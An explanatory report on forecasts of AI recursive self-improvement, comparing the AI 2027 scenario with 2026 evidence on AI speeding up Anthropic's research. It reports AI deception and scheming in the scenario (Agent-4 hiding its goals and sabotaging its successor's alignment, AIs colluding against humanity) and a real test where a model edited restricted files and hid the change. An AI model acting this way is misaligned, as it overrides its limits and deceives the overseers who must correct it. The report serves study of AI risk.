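# Timelines to recursive self-improvement in AI: how close the AI 2027 scenario is, and how to choose work when the date is uncertain

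## What is recursive self-improvement, and what does a timeline to it measure?

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the process in which AI systems develop better AI systems, so each improvement helps produce the next. The statistician I. J. Good argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design even better machines. He expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

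Current discussion of recursive self-improvement starts with AI that does part of the research at the companies that build it. This is a much earlier stage than the one Good started from, a machine that already surpasses every human at all intellectual work.

### The research loop

A company that trains leading AI models repeats a cycle. A researcher has an idea, such as a better way to filter training data. Someone writes the code to try it, and the team runs an experiment, usually on a small model because large ones need so much computing power. The team evaluates the results and uses the ideas it keeps in a big training run. This produces a new model, which the staff use in the next cycle.

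People still choose most of the research directions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes in *When AI builds itself* that the remaining human advantage is research taste, the skill of choosing which ideas and experiments to pursue and knowing when to abandon one. In a safety project that Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents designed every experiment, but people had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric.

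As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Engineers set the goal, direct the work and review the results, and their review has become a bottleneck. Claude also matches or beats skilled people at carrying out an experiment that someone else has specified well.

Language models now evaluate other models' outputs on a massive scale, according to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of a July 2025 expert workshop. AI also helps prepare and maintain training runs. One company employee at the workshop had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks on which a model learns by trial and reward. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude traced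 the fault to a single debugging flag in about two hours, a task that would normally take two to three days.

Most of these details come from Anthropic, which is describing its own product and has an interest in how they look. But the workshop participants, who came from several companies and from outside the industry, gave the same general picture of heavy AI use in engineering.

### From helping to running the whole loop

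Self-improvement comes in degrees. Toner and colleagues describe AI research and development (AI R&D) as a ladder with four rungs: engineering, conducting experiments, coming up with ideas, and strategy and leadership. AI that fixes a bug in the training code is already contributing to its successor in a small way. Full automation also requires AI to handle strategy and leadership, and they warn that there may be little evidence of progress on the upper rungs until shortly before full automation.

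The "self" in recursive self-improvement is the line of AI systems, so no program has to rewrite itself. A model that writes training code today is not changed by that work. The company uses the work to train a different model later, and that model takes over the job. For now, people still help build each new system.

So RSI has no natural starting date, and whether it "has started" can depend on the definition. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that RSI is not a single moment, but finds it useful to speak of a point when it has clearly begun in earnest, with humans less and less involved and progress that keeps getting faster. Anthropic uses the term more narrowly, for a system that could design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and says that no such system exists yet.

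### The milestones

Forecasters deal with this by defining intermediate milestones. The ones in the table come from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published the AI 2027 scenario in April 2025.

| Milestone | Test |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | A leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would choose the AI, on its own, over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. |
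| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | The AI is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. |
| Superintelligence (ASI) | At virtually all cognitive tasks, the AI's lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional. |

The wording for AC follows *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), and the wording for SAR and TED-AI follows *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026). The definition of superintelligence comes from *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025).

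The first two tests compare AI alone with people alone. A company could reach the AC milestone and still keep every engineer, because engineers and AI together do better than either alone. Mass layoffs are therefore a poor sign of whether AI has reached the milestone.

The SAR differs from the AC mainly in having better research taste. Automated coding lets a company run experiments faster, and better taste lets it learn more from each one. In the December 2025 version of the model, the AC may use at most 5% of the project's computing power and the SAR at most 1% of the company's, so an AI that needs more than that to do the job does not count.

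A SAR need only be good at AI research, while TED-AI is much broader. Under the AI Futures Project's test, a TED-AI could fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States if it had a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. Some of the workshop participants thought it obvious that skill at AI research would carry over to other work that easily, while others expected each new field to need its own costly data and trial and error.

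### Timeline, takeoff and window

A timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated milestone. The milestone has to be stated because two people who both say "2029" may be predicting different events. Mowshowitz lists several possible milestones, including a particular capability, an impact in the physical world, and humans being functionally out of the loop in AI research.

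Takeoff is the course and speed of progress after AI has taken over most AI research. A forecast of when that point will arrive does not determine how fast progress will be afterwards. In the AI Futures Project's simulations, some runs went from SAR to superintelligence within months, while in others the feedback weakened and further progress had to wait for more computing power. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note from an organisation that evaluates AI systems, covers only the time to AC or SAR. Older texts may define takeoff differently. An Open Philanthropy report measured it from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them, so takeoff by that definition begins well before AI research is automated.

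The window is the time during which a person's work can still affect how the transition goes. It closes, at the latest, at what Mowshowitz calls the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome in practice. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who now works there, estimated in November 2020 that there was a roughly 50% chance of reaching the point of no return by 2030.

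The window may close sooner for a particular person. A safety technique that a company needs before it trains a SAR is much less useful if it arrives a month later. Toner and colleagues describe a case in which research accelerates enormously in secret inside companies, with few visible effects until the resulting systems begin to operate outside. A policy adviser could then lose most of their influence without noticing the milestone. Toner and colleagues also describe the opposite case, where AI that has automated AI research still needs slow, data-hungry adaptation before it can do much elsewhere. This gives governments time to respond and keeps the window open well past SAR.

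### Acceleration, labour uplift and effective compute

Claims about how much AI "speeds up" research can refer to labour uplift or to acceleration. Labour uplift is how many times faster researchers work with AI than without it. Acceleration is how many times faster overall AI capabilities advance than at a stated earlier rate, and it is usually much smaller than labour uplift.

To see why, one needs the idea of effective compute. Better algorithms and better data let a company reach the same level of capability with less training compute, the computing power that goes into training a model. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the usual definition:

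effective compute = compute efficiency gain × training compute

If a company triples its training compute and also halves the compute needed for any given capability, its effective compute grows sixfold. The efficiency gain is poorly measured. Published estimates of the yearly gain in the first, largest phase of training run from about 1.1 times to 300 times. One best guess for all training is 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. The appendix to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) points out that effective compute also depends on the measure of capability chosen, because "the same capability" is undefined without one.

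In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates the labour uplift behind a doubling in the pace of AI progress. She starts from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic's recent progress was about twice as fast as before. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, but Cotra's arithmetic holds for any doubling.

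Suppose training compute and software each used to contribute one unit of growth a year, measured on a logarithmic scale so their contributions add. Doubling the total means going from two units a year to four. If compute still contributes one, software must contribute three, which is three times its previous rate. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, but widens the range to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about how large the speedup is and how much of it AI caused.

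Software progress in turn needs both labour and experiment compute, the computing power that researchers spend on testing ideas. Cotra uses a standard formula from economics, the Cobb–Douglas function, and gives the two inputs about equal weight:

software progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

With experiment compute unchanged, doubling software progress takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times, a labour uplift of roughly 4 to 9. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. Cotra guesses that the necessary uplift is now about 10, though she calls this very uncertain. These figures also depend a good deal on giving labour and compute equal weight. If labour had a weight of two-thirds, tripling software progress would take an uplift of only about five.

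Cotra compares an uplift of ten to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside, which would help far more than giving each one nine extra colleagues.

These quantities are easy to confuse in Anthropic's own figures from 2026. Its typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter as in 2024, which Anthropic says almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would without AI. That is an estimate of labour uplift, and Anthropic thinks it is somewhat high. Neither figure measures acceleration, so neither is a sound basis for extrapolating AI progress.

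### Median and mode

Because a timeline is a distribution, anyone who quotes a single year has summarised it, and there is more than one way to do so. The mode is the most likely year. The median is the date by which the probability reaches 50%. For AI milestones the two often differ, since a milestone cannot arrive in the past but could arrive very late or never. These invented numbers show the effect:

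| Year of arrival | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 25% | 25% |
| 2028 | 20% | 45% |
| 2029 | 15% | 60% |
| 2030 | 10% | 70% |
| 2031–2035 | 15% | 85% |
| Later or never | 15% | 100% |

The mode, or single most likely year, is 2027, but the cumulative probability does not pass 50% until 2029. Someone with these beliefs could still bet three to one against 2027.

Real forecasts can be far more lopsided. In August 2026 Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by June 2027, 50% by January 2030 and 90% only by October 2070. The early side of that range is under three years long and the late side is more than forty. (He and his colleagues have since moved to much earlier dates.)

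When the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, the year in the title was its authors' mode, the year they thought most likely. Kokotajlo's median for human-expert-level AI was already 2028, and by January 2026 it had moved to December 2030. The AI Futures Project complained that the Washington Post compared the old mode with the new median, which made the forecast seem to have changed more than it had.

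### "Assuming no deliberate slowdown"

Most of this group's forecasts now describe what will happen if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. They account for ordinary obstacles such as a shortage of chips, but not for a government order to stop or an agreement among companies to hold back. In August 2026 the group's members acknowledged that they had never been clear about this condition, and that some of them had been assuming the opposite of what their documentation implied.

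A forecast conditional on no slowdown gives earlier dates than a forecast of what will actually happen. The gap depends on how likely a slowdown is. Read as conditional, the table above gives a 60% chance of arrival by the end of 2029. If there is a 25% chance of a slowdown that would cut this to 20%, the overall chance is 50% (0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20%).

The group prefers the conditional version because it considers it more informative. It is also useful for planning because it separates a judgement about technology from a guess about politics. But it is easy to misread. For someone trying to bring about a slowdown, the conditional date describes what happens if nobody succeeds. And if companies or governments do hold back, a late milestone will not show that the forecast was wrong.

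## What did AI 2027 predict, and how does reality compare so far?

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a fictional month-by-month account of a company that automates its own research and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. Its five authors are former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, forecaster Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text in a livelier style. They started from the present and kept asking what would happen next until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and began again, many times. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

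*AI 2027* says it aims for predictive accuracy and does not recommend anything. Its authors thought 2027 was the most likely year, but their medians were later. *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander's announcement on Astral Codex Ten, put the medians of Kokotajlo's co-authors in the later 2020s or early 2030s and suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario". The authors were more confident in the part up to the end of 2026, which mostly extended existing trends, than in the events of 2027, which they thought could run up to five times slower or faster.

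### From coding agents to superintelligence

AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose rivals are three to nine months behind. In mid-2025 AI agents are useful but unreliable. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that helps with AI research, because automating any part of that research speeds up the rest. Its model Agent-1 codes well when someone divides the job into small, clear tasks. During 2026 China gives almost half of its AI computing power to one group of companies, and late in the year the US Department of Defense begins contracting with OpenBrain.

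In January 2027 Agent-2 is nearly as good as the top human experts at designing and running experiments, but three-quarters of OpenBrain's scientists still have better research taste. The company keeps the model in-house, but China steals it in February.

Thousands of copies of Agent-2 help to make two advances. One lets a model carry its thoughts forward as long lists of numbers, which hold far more information than text but which people cannot read. The other trains a model to quickly reach answers that previously took it long deliberation. Together they produce Agent-3, a superhuman coder, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but faster and more cheaply. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, a workforce equal to 50,000 copies of the best human coder working at 30 times normal speed. Research speeds up much less than coding, because experiments still need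 computing power and extra coding labour brings diminishing returns.

OpenBrain uses its new coders to build practice tasks for the skills that Agent-3 lacks, especially research taste. By September, this work produces Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human.

| Scenario date | Speed of algorithmic progress, compared with no AI help | State of the research |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5× | Agent-1 handles routine coding |
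| January 2027 | 3× | Each researcher manages a team of AIs |
| March 2027 | 4× | Agent-3 automates coding |
| June 2027 | 10× | Most human staff can no longer contribute |
| August 2027 | 25× | AI dominates the research |
| September 2027 | 50× | Agent-4 makes a year's progress every week |

The AI Futures Project gives a multiplier of 2,000 for superintelligence, which the story reaches in December.

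These multipliers apply only to progress in algorithms. AI 2027 attributes about half of AI progress to better algorithms and half to growth in computing power, which AI does not speed up in the scenario. The tenfold figure for June therefore means that overall AI progress is about five times as fast. A high multiplier also cannot last indefinitely. If research at the ordinary pace would run out of improvements in five to ten years, research at 100 times that pace would run out in 18 to 37 days.

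The central problem in AI 2027 is a failure of training. OpenBrain can check whether Agent-4 completes a task, but outside a narrow range it cannot tell honest claims from ones that only look honest. Agent-4 ends up with different goals from the ones OpenBrain wrote down, and it secretly works to make its successor loyal to itself. Researchers find signs of this, and a whistleblower leaks their memo. In October 2027, with China two months behind, a committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

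In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 builds Agent-5, which wins the trust of the government and military and directs a huge build-up of robots. American and Chinese AIs agree on a joint successor that serves neither country, and in mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

In the "slowdown" ending, the vote is instead 6–4 in favor of slowing down. OpenBrain brings in outside researchers, shuts Agent-4 down and returns to models that reason in readable English. The government gives OpenBrain most of the computing power of its American rivals. In April 2028, OpenBrain builds a superintelligent AI that does what its overseers want, which leaves a very small group of executives and officials in control of it.

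### The February 2026 grading

Ten months after publishing AI 2027, the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated how fast reality moved relative to the scenario on each numerical prediction, and found that overall progress was roughly 65% as fast as predicted.

That figure depends on the weighting. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, and the group did not want those to dominate, so it averaged within categories first, which gave between 58% and 66%. Weighting all 15 equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

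The accuracy of individual predictions varied widely. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the scenario predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%, barely above the starting 72%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. Computing power grew mostly as expected, although the group doubted that anyone had done a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The group could not be sure because companies disclose so little about their training runs.

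Growth in models' time horizons was hard to interpret even with good data. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes at a given success rate. At an 80% success rate, time horizons were growing 1.04 times as fast as in a typical forecast that led to a superhuman coder in March 2027. They were growing only 0.66 times as fast as in the curve the group had published with the scenario, because that curve contained an error.

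Most of AI 2027's descriptive predictions held up, including that agents would be unreliable and struggle to find users. One clear error was the size of OpenBrain's lead, since the group estimated the real gap between the top American companies at zero to two months. This matters for the slowdown ending because a company with so small a lead can hardly pause for long before a competitor passes it.

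In the scenario, the takeoff fills 2027, starting 21 months after publication and ending 33 months after. At 65% of that pace, those figures become about 32 and 51 months, which puts the takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029. The group also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so its adjusted range was mid-2028 to mid-2030. It had not yet made clear whether its forecasts assumed that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

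The weakest item was AI's speedup of software research, which is also the item closest to recursive self-improvement. The group said this was mainly because it had lowered its estimate of the speedup in early 2025. Its new figure for the end of 2025 was about the same as its old figure for the scenario's starting point. In a randomised trial by METR, experienced open-source developers took longer with early-2025 AI tools than without them. In a later survey, Anthropic's technical staff reported a median coding speedup of two times. Neither the trial nor the survey measured the speedup of AI research as a whole.

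A critic at Second Thoughts, an AI blog, pointed out that this speedup had reached only 17% of the prediction by the group's own scoring. The 65% came mostly from things like benchmark scores and data centres. The objection is fair, because a world with the predicted data centres but no faster research would not be following the scenario. One of the graders replied that the leading companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction, but revenue is also indirect evidence.

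### Behind in February, ahead in November

On 10 November 2026 Lifland and colleagues announced that reality was now ahead of AI 2027. They calculated that if METR's estimates for Anthropic are right, AI is making the company's overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it was historically, which puts the AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the scenario.

This is consistent with the February grade, which averaged many measures, from bug-fixing scores to OpenAI's valuation, as of the end of 2025. The November figure covers one quantity at one company in the autumn of 2026, and that quantity can be ahead of the scenario's schedule even if valuations and benchmarks are behind it.

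The difference in dates probably matters more than the difference in what was measured. AI-driven research speed went from the scenario's worst result in February to its best in November, so either it rose steeply in between or the earlier evidence missed a speedup that was already happening. The fourfold median in the March 2026 survey of Anthropic's research staff suggests the rise was real, although its question was not identical to the earlier one about coding.

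The figures also measure different things. The scenario has AI roughly doubling the speed of algorithmic progress by the end of 2026. If computing power grows at its usual rate, that makes overall progress only about 1.5 times as fast. An overall figure of 1.7 is therefore above the scenario's equivalent of about 1.5, although it looks low next to 2.

The five-month lead is much less certain than the February grade, which was based largely on published numbers. METR would not be surprised if Anthropic's true acceleration were anywhere from 1.3 to 3, including acceleration from causes other than AI. At 1.3, the scenario would still be ahead of reality.

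### The scenario beside events

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, helped produce the original timelines forecast and was its most cautious contributor. In April 2025 its forecasters predicted a superhuman coder in 2032, because they expected research bottlenecks, commercial distractions and government intervention to slow progress. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) revisited the scenario a year later and found an "unnerving number of parallels". The table includes the main ones.

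| Prediction | In the scenario | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agents | Early 2026: good at small, clear tasks. March 2027: better than the best engineer at all coding. | By May 2026 Claude wrote over 80% of the code Anthropic merged, under human direction and review. |
| Research speed | End of 2026: AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast. | November 2026: AI makes Anthropic's overall progress about 1.7 times as fast, by the estimate of Lifland and colleagues. |
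| Revenue | End of 2026: $55 billion a year at the leading company. | The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI at about $50 billion a year at the end of November 2026. |
| Security | Late 2025: coding models become good hackers. February 2027: China steals Agent-2. | April 2026: Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious unknown flaws, some in every major operating system and browser. |
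| Government role | Late 2026: first direct defence contracts. August 2027: plans to seize rivals' data centres. | July 2025: a $200 million Pentagon contract for Anthropic. February 2026: the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. |
| Misbehaviour by AI agents | Late 2025: flattery, and lies in staged tests. September 2027: hidden sabotage of safety research. | April 2026: in a test, Mythos Preview edited restricted files and hid the change without being told to. |

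AI 2027's predictions about hacking match reality most closely. Anthropic attributed Mythos Preview's hacking abilities to general progress in coding and reasoning, which is how Agent-1 acquires its own in the story. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander also expected AI hacking to frighten people before AI bioterrorism did.

Some other parallels are looser. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to roughly 40 organisations, and FutureSearch compared this with OpenBrain keeping Agent-2 to itself. But OpenBrain hides what its model can do, while Anthropic published its findings. In June 2026 Anthropic also released a model of the same class to the public, with added safeguards. Mythos Preview also broke out of a sealed test environment and emailed a researcher, but the researchers had told it to try to escape. The hidden file edit is better evidence of misbehaviour because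 nobody had asked for it.

The US government became involved earlier than AI 2027 predicted, and in a different way. In the scenario, OpenBrain stays mostly on good terms with the White House until October 2027, when officials worry that it is becoming too powerful and consider replacing its chief executive. In reality, Anthropic refused some of the Pentagon's terms, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. That order stood until a judge blocked the designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon also threatened to make Anthropic remove safety restrictions under the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the government power over private industry. Officials in the scenario want to use the same law to pool computing power. OpenAI, which accepted the terms Anthropic refused, more closely resembles OpenBrain in the earlier part of the scenario.

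In April 2026, FutureSearch saw little sign of China and took this as evidence against a major Chinese role. That was premature, because the scenario places China's AI push in mid-2026 and its theft of model weights in 2027.

Despite these parallels, FutureSearch moved its forecast only one year earlier, from 2032 to 2031, and still thought a superhuman coder in March 2027 unlikely. The small change is reasonable because most of the parallels concern politics and security. They make the story's later political events more believable but don't show that research will speed up as the story predicts. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's authors, had moved further, bringing his median for an Automated Coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. FutureSearch was also writing half a year before METR's assessment of Anthropic, which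 is the strongest evidence so far that the scenario's central mechanism is at work.

### What nobody can judge yet

The predictions that made AI 2027 famous are all for dates after December 2026. They include the theft of a leading model in February 2027, a superhuman coder in March, and superintelligence nine months later. Progress so far is little evidence of how fast that last step would go, because it depends on AI speeding up AI research much more than it did in 2025 or 2026.

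It is also too early to say whether an AI will develop its own goals and conceal them, as Agent-4 does. Much depends on whether companies adopt the unreadable form of reasoning that the story introduces in March 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought the first AIs to automate research might still reason in mostly honest English. Misaligned goals would then be much easier to notice, and the authors said their story would be "importantly different and more optimistic".

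In February 2026 the group warned that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to say confidently whether takeoff would begin in 2027. Lifland and colleagues now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Mowshowitz puts the chance somewhat under 50% and worries that some people have begun to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline instead of one possibility.

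## How much is AI already speeding up Anthropic's research?

In October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had until the autumn of 2025, according to an assessment METR published on 5 November. The AI Futures Project relied on this estimate when it announced that events had moved ahead of its scenario. METR described its access to Anthropic's internal data as unprecedented, but readers can check only part of its case, and critics dispute how much of the speedup comes from AI.

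### What METR saw

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

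The data included scores for unreleased models and the dates when most employees first got to use them. Those dates matter because a model may help build its successor long before the public hears of it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but it gave METR more than METR had expected.

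METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and it redacted most of the key evidence. METR published a table of what it had seen but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic told METR that it made the redactions to protect information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

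METR also disclosed two facts that bear on its independence. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. The direction of any resulting bias is unclear, because a high estimate makes Anthropic's engineers look good but also strengthens the case for regulating the company.

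### About twice the earlier pace

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task has a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. Choosing a research direction is not well specified, so the estimate is a poor measure of research taste.

The main evidence that METR could publish is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025.

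| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5–2.8×) |
| AECI, before adding the newest internal models | About 1.7× |
| AECI, other choices of analysis | 1.1–2.9× |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4× |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2×, with 1.3× or 3× no surprise |

The 95% interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because it reflects only the error in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. The range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes from varying the analysis, particularly the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. That assumption matters because points on the index have no natural size, so to say that progress doubled, we have to decide whether ten points near the top of the scale represent as much improvement as ten points lower down. Most of the alternatives fit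 the data about equally well, so we can't tell from the scores alone which is right.

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case a comparison that includes everyone's models could underrate its progress.

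The newest internal models strengthen the case for a lasting change in Anthropic's rate of progress. The public models alone could be explained by a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and then a return to the old rate, but Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that this explanation fails once the unreleased models are included. However, Anthropic progressed rather slowly for a while before late 2025, which could exaggerate the contrast. Its benchmarks are also nearly saturated, meaning the best models already get most answers right, so the scores distinguish them less well.

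The public data therefore support some acceleration much more firmly than a doubling. METR's figure of two also relies on the evidence that Anthropic redacted, so readers' confidence in it should depend largely on how much they trust METR.

### AI's share of the speedup

METR was confident faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. AI alone would then raise the pace to roughly 1.7 times the old one, the figure Lifland and colleagues used.

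The 80% is a subjective estimate, and METR's reasons for it are redacted. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speedup came from AI. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that needing a day or two to code each idea used to deter people from some experiments, and that they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

For now, AI mostly speeds up work that people direct. METR reported that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot see how METR reached this conclusion.

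### From a doubling to a tenfold uplift

Cotra estimates that a doubling now takes a labour uplift of about ten. Her estimate has three steps, and each depends on an assumption that could change the result a lot. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted parts.

The first step goes from overall progress to progress in algorithms. Suppose training compute used to supply a share *s* of all progress and still grows at its old rate. If overall progress doubles, algorithms must then improve faster by a factor of

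(2 − s) / (1 − s)

The factor is 3 if compute accounted for half of past progress and 2.5 if it accounted for a third. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.

The second step goes from algorithms to labour. If labour has weight *a* in producing better algorithms, and experiment compute stays on its old trend, then

labour uplift = (speedup in algorithms)^(1/a)

With Cotra's equal weights, the exponent is 2, which gives her range of 4 to 9. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, uses a model in which labour has a weight of 0.55. This lowers the range to about 3.5 to 7.4.

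The third step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Before AI helped much, growth in staff and computing power roughly made up for this. Faster research makes ideas harder to find sooner, but staff still grows at the old rate, so AI has to make up a widening gap.

An invented example shows how quickly this can matter. Suppose each ordinary year of progress makes further progress 30% harder, and ordinary growth in staff and compute exactly offsets that. Algorithms then start improving at 2.5 times the old rate, which takes a labour uplift of 6.25. After six months, the company has made fifteen months' worth of progress with only six months' growth in staff and compute. The missing nine months of growth leave further progress about 22% harder than it would be if staff and compute had kept up. Because labour has only half the weight, offsetting this takes 48% more labour, so the uplift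 has to rise to about 9 to keep the pace steady.

Cotra's figure of about 10 comes from reasoning of this kind.

### What the code suggests

In July, Thomas Kwa, also at METR, had used the eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's staff merged per day to estimate how much more research they were doing (Kwa, 2026). If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and AI helps with nothing else, a standard economic model gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times as much research.

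The estimated uplift is about 2.8 whether extra code is a good or a poor replacement for other research work. If it is a poor replacement, researchers would move their time away from coding, so AI must have made coding extremely fast for total code output to rise eightfold. If it is a good replacement, they would spend nearly all their time coding, and a smaller speedup per hour would explain the same rise. The extreme case, in which code is useless without a matching amount of other work, is impossible because code output could then have doubled at most.

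The quality of the code matters more. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, Kwa's estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. If AI also writes nearly twice as many lines for the same job, the estimate falls to about 2. Making other work 1.3 times as fast would raise the estimate from 2.8 to 3.2. Kwa's best guess for the uplift from coding agents alone was about 2.5.

Kwa also thought that an uplift of about 3.5 would be enough to double the speed of research, well below Cotra's figure. Most of the gap arises because his figure is for doubling research output, which takes an uplift of 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5, in Greenblatt's model, while hers is for doubling the improvement of the models. Part of that improvement comes from training compute that AI has not sped up, and Cotra also allows for new ideas getting harder to find.

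The gap between 2.5 and 10 is more serious. If training compute accounted for half of past progress, an uplift of 2.5 in Cotra's formula makes overall progress only about 1.3 times as fast, which is at the bottom of METR's range. Kwa's figure comes from the second quarter, and Anthropic's staff had better models by October. Even so, both figures can be right only if the uplift quadrupled within months or AI helps greatly with work other than coding.

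### The staff's own estimate

In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff used emoji reactions to report that their most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. Cotra finds that the results agree surprisingly well with her own estimate, but METR treats the polls as very loose evidence.

In METR's 2025 trial, AI slowed developers down by about 20%, but they believed it had made them about 20% faster. Kwa attributes part of that error to inexperience with AI, which would not apply to Anthropic's staff. But in May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that even a more formal staff survey provided little evidence, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

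In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) suspects that asking people to state their productivity gain as a multiple leads to large answers. Someone who reports being 12 times as productive might hesitate to claim a gain of 1,100%. Tadepalli had largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier explainer, where he used a sevenfold uplift to account for AI making overall progress about 1.6 times as fast. He changed his mind after calculating that, if AI really made every researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experiment compute, than its best AI models. He doubts that the company's researchers would agree.

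Both percentages follow from Greenblatt's model if extra people are a poor substitute for faster people, so that it takes four times the staff to do the work of a team at double speed. Matching a sevenfold speedup would then take 49 times the staff, and a company that kept the AI could lose all but one in 49 researchers and still break even. The same arithmetic for other uplifts gives:

| Labour uplift | Researchers the company would lose rather than its AI | Experiment compute it would lose rather than its AI |
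|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 41% | 27% |
| 2.5× | 84% | 67% |
| 4× | 94% | 82% |
| 7× | 98% | 91% |
| 12× | 99% | 95% |

The first row is close to what OpenAI's researchers answered when the company asked them about such trades. But they were comparing the newest models with GPT-5.2, so their answers leave out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed.

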